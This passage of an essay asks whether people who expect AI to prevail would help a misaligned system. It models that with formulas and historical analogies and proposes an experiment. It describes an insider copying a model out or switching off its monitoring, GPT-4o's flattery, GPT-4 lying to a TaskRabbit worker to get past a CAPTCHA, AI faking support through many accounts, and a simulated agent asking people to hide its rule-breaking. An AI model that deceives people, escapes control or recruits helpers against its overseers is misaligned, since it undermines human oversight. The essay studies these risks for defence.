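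There is also no party to join and no obvious leader to follow. A German in March 1933 knew who had won, but someone in 2026 who thinks AI will win doesn't know which system to support, because several companies run many systems that need not share aims. Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, a person who expects machines to prevail could side with a system that accepts human control against a misaligned one. That expectation would help a misaligned AI recruit supporters only if it were clearly ahead of the other systems.

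### Whether the better decision-maker should rule

A newer argument for handing power to AI appeals to its good results rather than its inevitability. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions in reporting that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once AI demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters of the argument compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer.

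This argument is better than Lindbergh's or Engels's because it gives a reason for the handover other than its inevitability. But the comparison with cars works only where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so counting them measures success. No similar count would settle how much to tax the rich or whether to go to war.

Amodei rejected the position that Mills's article associated with him. In a post printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions. He argued that even if it did, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this applied "word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where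 he often favours automation. His earlier remark that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake is about tasks under this distinction, but The Straits Times noted that he did not address it.

The distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain. If Ball is right, a long series of sensible decisions to automate particular tasks could leave people with little to govern. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, have also spoken against a handover, and Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans while selling much the same products. They all work for competing companies, so what they allow their systems to do is better evidence of their views than what they post.

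None of these people proposes handing power to a misaligned AI. The argument from results depends on the AI being trustworthy, but a system could perform well for years before anyone discovered that its aims were different. People persuaded by the argument might therefore give power to a misaligned AI by mistake. They would have more in common with the German conservatives who helped Hitler into office because they thought they could rely on him than with people who joined him because he seemed certain to win.

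### What an early supporter could expect

For now the rewards of backing AI come from companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and employees who own shares have a reason to believe in a future full of AI, much as Orwell's officials had a reason to believe in a managerial one. Other workers face something closer to a threat. Amazon employees complained in AECJ's *AI Open Letter* that "work with it or be replaced" had become a mantra at the company. Pressure like this gets people to use the tools without making them loyal to an AI, and here it helped produce a protest.

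A misaligned AI that wanted human helpers would have to offer them something. If it had obtained money, it could pay them at once. A promise of privileges after its victory would be worth much less. The Nazi party still needed teachers and policemen once it was in power, but an AI that could run power stations and factories without people would not need its former helpers, and nobody could make it keep its word. Helpers who trusted its promise would be making the same mistake as Déat, who assumed that Hitler wanted a French partner.

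The early-joining formula can take this into account. Let *k* be the chance that the winner keeps its promise to early supporters, and suppose that if it doesn't, they fare the same as everyone else. Joining early then pays only if *p* is above

*S* / (*k*(*E* − *L*) + *S*).

With the earlier values of 10 for *E*, 4 for *L* and 9 for *S*, someone who fully trusts the promise joins when *p* exceeds 0.60. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that the promise will be kept, the threshold rises to 0.86. If he thinks there is no chance, he never joins, however certain he is that the AI will win. He also won't join if he expects the AI to kill everyone, because *E* and *L* are then equally bad.

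People might also join because of a threat rather than a promise. In 2010 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The idea became notorious as Roko's basilisk. It is an extreme form of the appeal to join early, because it threatens people on behalf of something that doesn't exist yet. Its weakness is that by the time the AI could punish anyone, doing so would no longer affect whether people had built it.

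An AI might also need very few helpers. The Nazis needed millions of votes, but one engineer with the right access might be able to copy a model to an outside computer or switch off the monitoring. If each of *n* people with access would independently help with probability *r*, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 500 people and *r* at one in a thousand, that is about 39 per cent. So even if hardly anybody who expects an AI to win would work for it, as the French figures suggest was the case with Germany, the few who would could matter more than they did in 1940. A company can reduce the danger cheaply by requiring two people to approve any sensitive step. On the same assumptions, the chance that both members of a given pair would help is one in a million.

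### Numbers and ways out

Ball said that people usually voice the silent consensus in whispers, if at all, which makes its size very hard to judge. Some people may go along with it because they think their colleagues believe it, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification. Others may believe it but keep quiet because the public would be appalled. The investor and writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, noted in November that the view had acquired a name, which at least lets people say openly whether they are for or against it.

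The July statement gave the other side visible numbers. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after publication, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. A threshold model would predict this growth, but people may just have heard about the statement on different days. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so many employees apparently saw some risk in asking for brakes, even alongside a thousand colleagues.

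An AI could also fake popular support by running thousands of accounts that praise it. People with no other way to judge its chances would then overestimate its support. Or it might have little use for human followers because, unlike a party of the 1930s, it could copy its most loyal members. Amodei described the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as acting like a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

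People who have gone along with AI can mostly still withdraw. An engineer can resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September. Withdrawing is harder for a company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work, and it might be impossible under a misaligned AI in lasting control. Darlan could change sides in 1942 because the Allies had an army he could side with. The equivalent today would be people who can still shut AI systems down and run essential services without them.

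The historical test by timing is whether support falls when the forecast fails. Forecasts about AI are often probabilities, so their failure is harder to recognise. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warned that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will say that everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He is right that someone who gave an event a one-in-three chance has not been refuted when it doesn't happen. But forecasters who keep moving the date should lose some credibility each time. Otherwise no evidence can count against their claim, just as none could count against Rubashov's faith in history.

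### People who have acted for AI systems

A few people have already sided with an AI system or acted on its behalf. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he introduced it to a lawyer. Google called his claims unfounded and dismissed him the following month. He talked about LaMDA as a friend and a person with rights, and he risked a good job for it. He did not argue that LaMDA was going to win, and attachment and moral conviction explain his actions well.

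Attachment also moved many of the users who protested in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. They described losing a companion, though other users had found the old model more useful. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. That spring the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had not wanted the model to flatter people, and the flattery may well have strengthened the loyalty that later brought the model back. A misaligned AI could attract defenders in the same way without persuading anyone that it would rule the world.

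Profit is the more likely motive for those who promoted Truth Terminal, an account on X that the artist Andy Ayrey ran with a language model. In 2024 Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency that the account promoted, and the coin's market value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. Traders who spread the account's messages stood to make money, and some clearly enjoyed the joke.

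Other helpers don't know they are helping an AI. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, they had it ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Nobody in these four cases seems to have acted because they thought AI was inevitable. But the cases are weak evidence that nobody would, because none of these systems looked like a future ruler, so belief in AI's inevitability had no chance to influence anyone. People who give way because they think resistance is hopeless are also harder to notice, since they mostly do nothing.

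### An experiment to test the link

The experiments by Kay, Laurin and their colleagues used forecasts about elections, tuition fees and speed limits, and the surveys measured what people wanted from AI. Neither kind of study can show whether believing AI will win makes someone more willing to help a misaligned system, but a new experiment could test this fairly directly.

Participants would be paid to supervise a simulated AI agent doing office work. Each would first read one of three randomly assigned articles. One would present AI control of society as certain, one would present it as likely but avoidable, and one would describe the history of computing without a forecast. Half of each group would also learn that the agent shares its bonus with people who help it. During the work, the agent would break one of its owner's rules and ask the participant not to interfere. The participant's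 next action would correspond to one of the three degrees of response.

| Degree of response | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Non-resistance | Does not report the violation, although reporting takes one click |
| Accommodation | Lets the agent do the next task with fewer checks |
| Joining | Deletes the record of the violation before the owner sees it |

The study would need to be much larger than most of the earlier ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of people delete the record after reading no forecast and 15 per cent do so after reading that AI control is certain. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, the researchers would need about 680 people in each group, or about 4,100 across all six. They would have to ask people afterwards how likely they thought AI control was, because the forecasts in Kay's study changed expectations only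 modestly. They would also have to ask how much people had come to like the agent. A human colleague would make the same request to a further group, to show how many people cover up for anyone who asks.

The history suggests that certainty would make people more likely to stay silent but hardly more likely to delete the record. If deletions rose only among people offered a share of the bonus, profit would be the better explanation. If people who read that AI control was likely but avoidable reported the agent more often than those who read no forecast, that would match the defiance in Laurin's experiments and suggest that warnings about AI do more good when they leave the outcome open.

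Deleting a record in a paid study is far less serious than helping a dangerous system escape, so the size of any effect would not carry over to the real situation. Researchers could get more relevant evidence by confidentially surveying employees of AI companies every few months, asking how likely they think AI is to take control and whether they would report a colleague who weakened a safeguard. They could then check whether the answers to both questions changed together after a disappointing model release or the announcement of a breakthrough.
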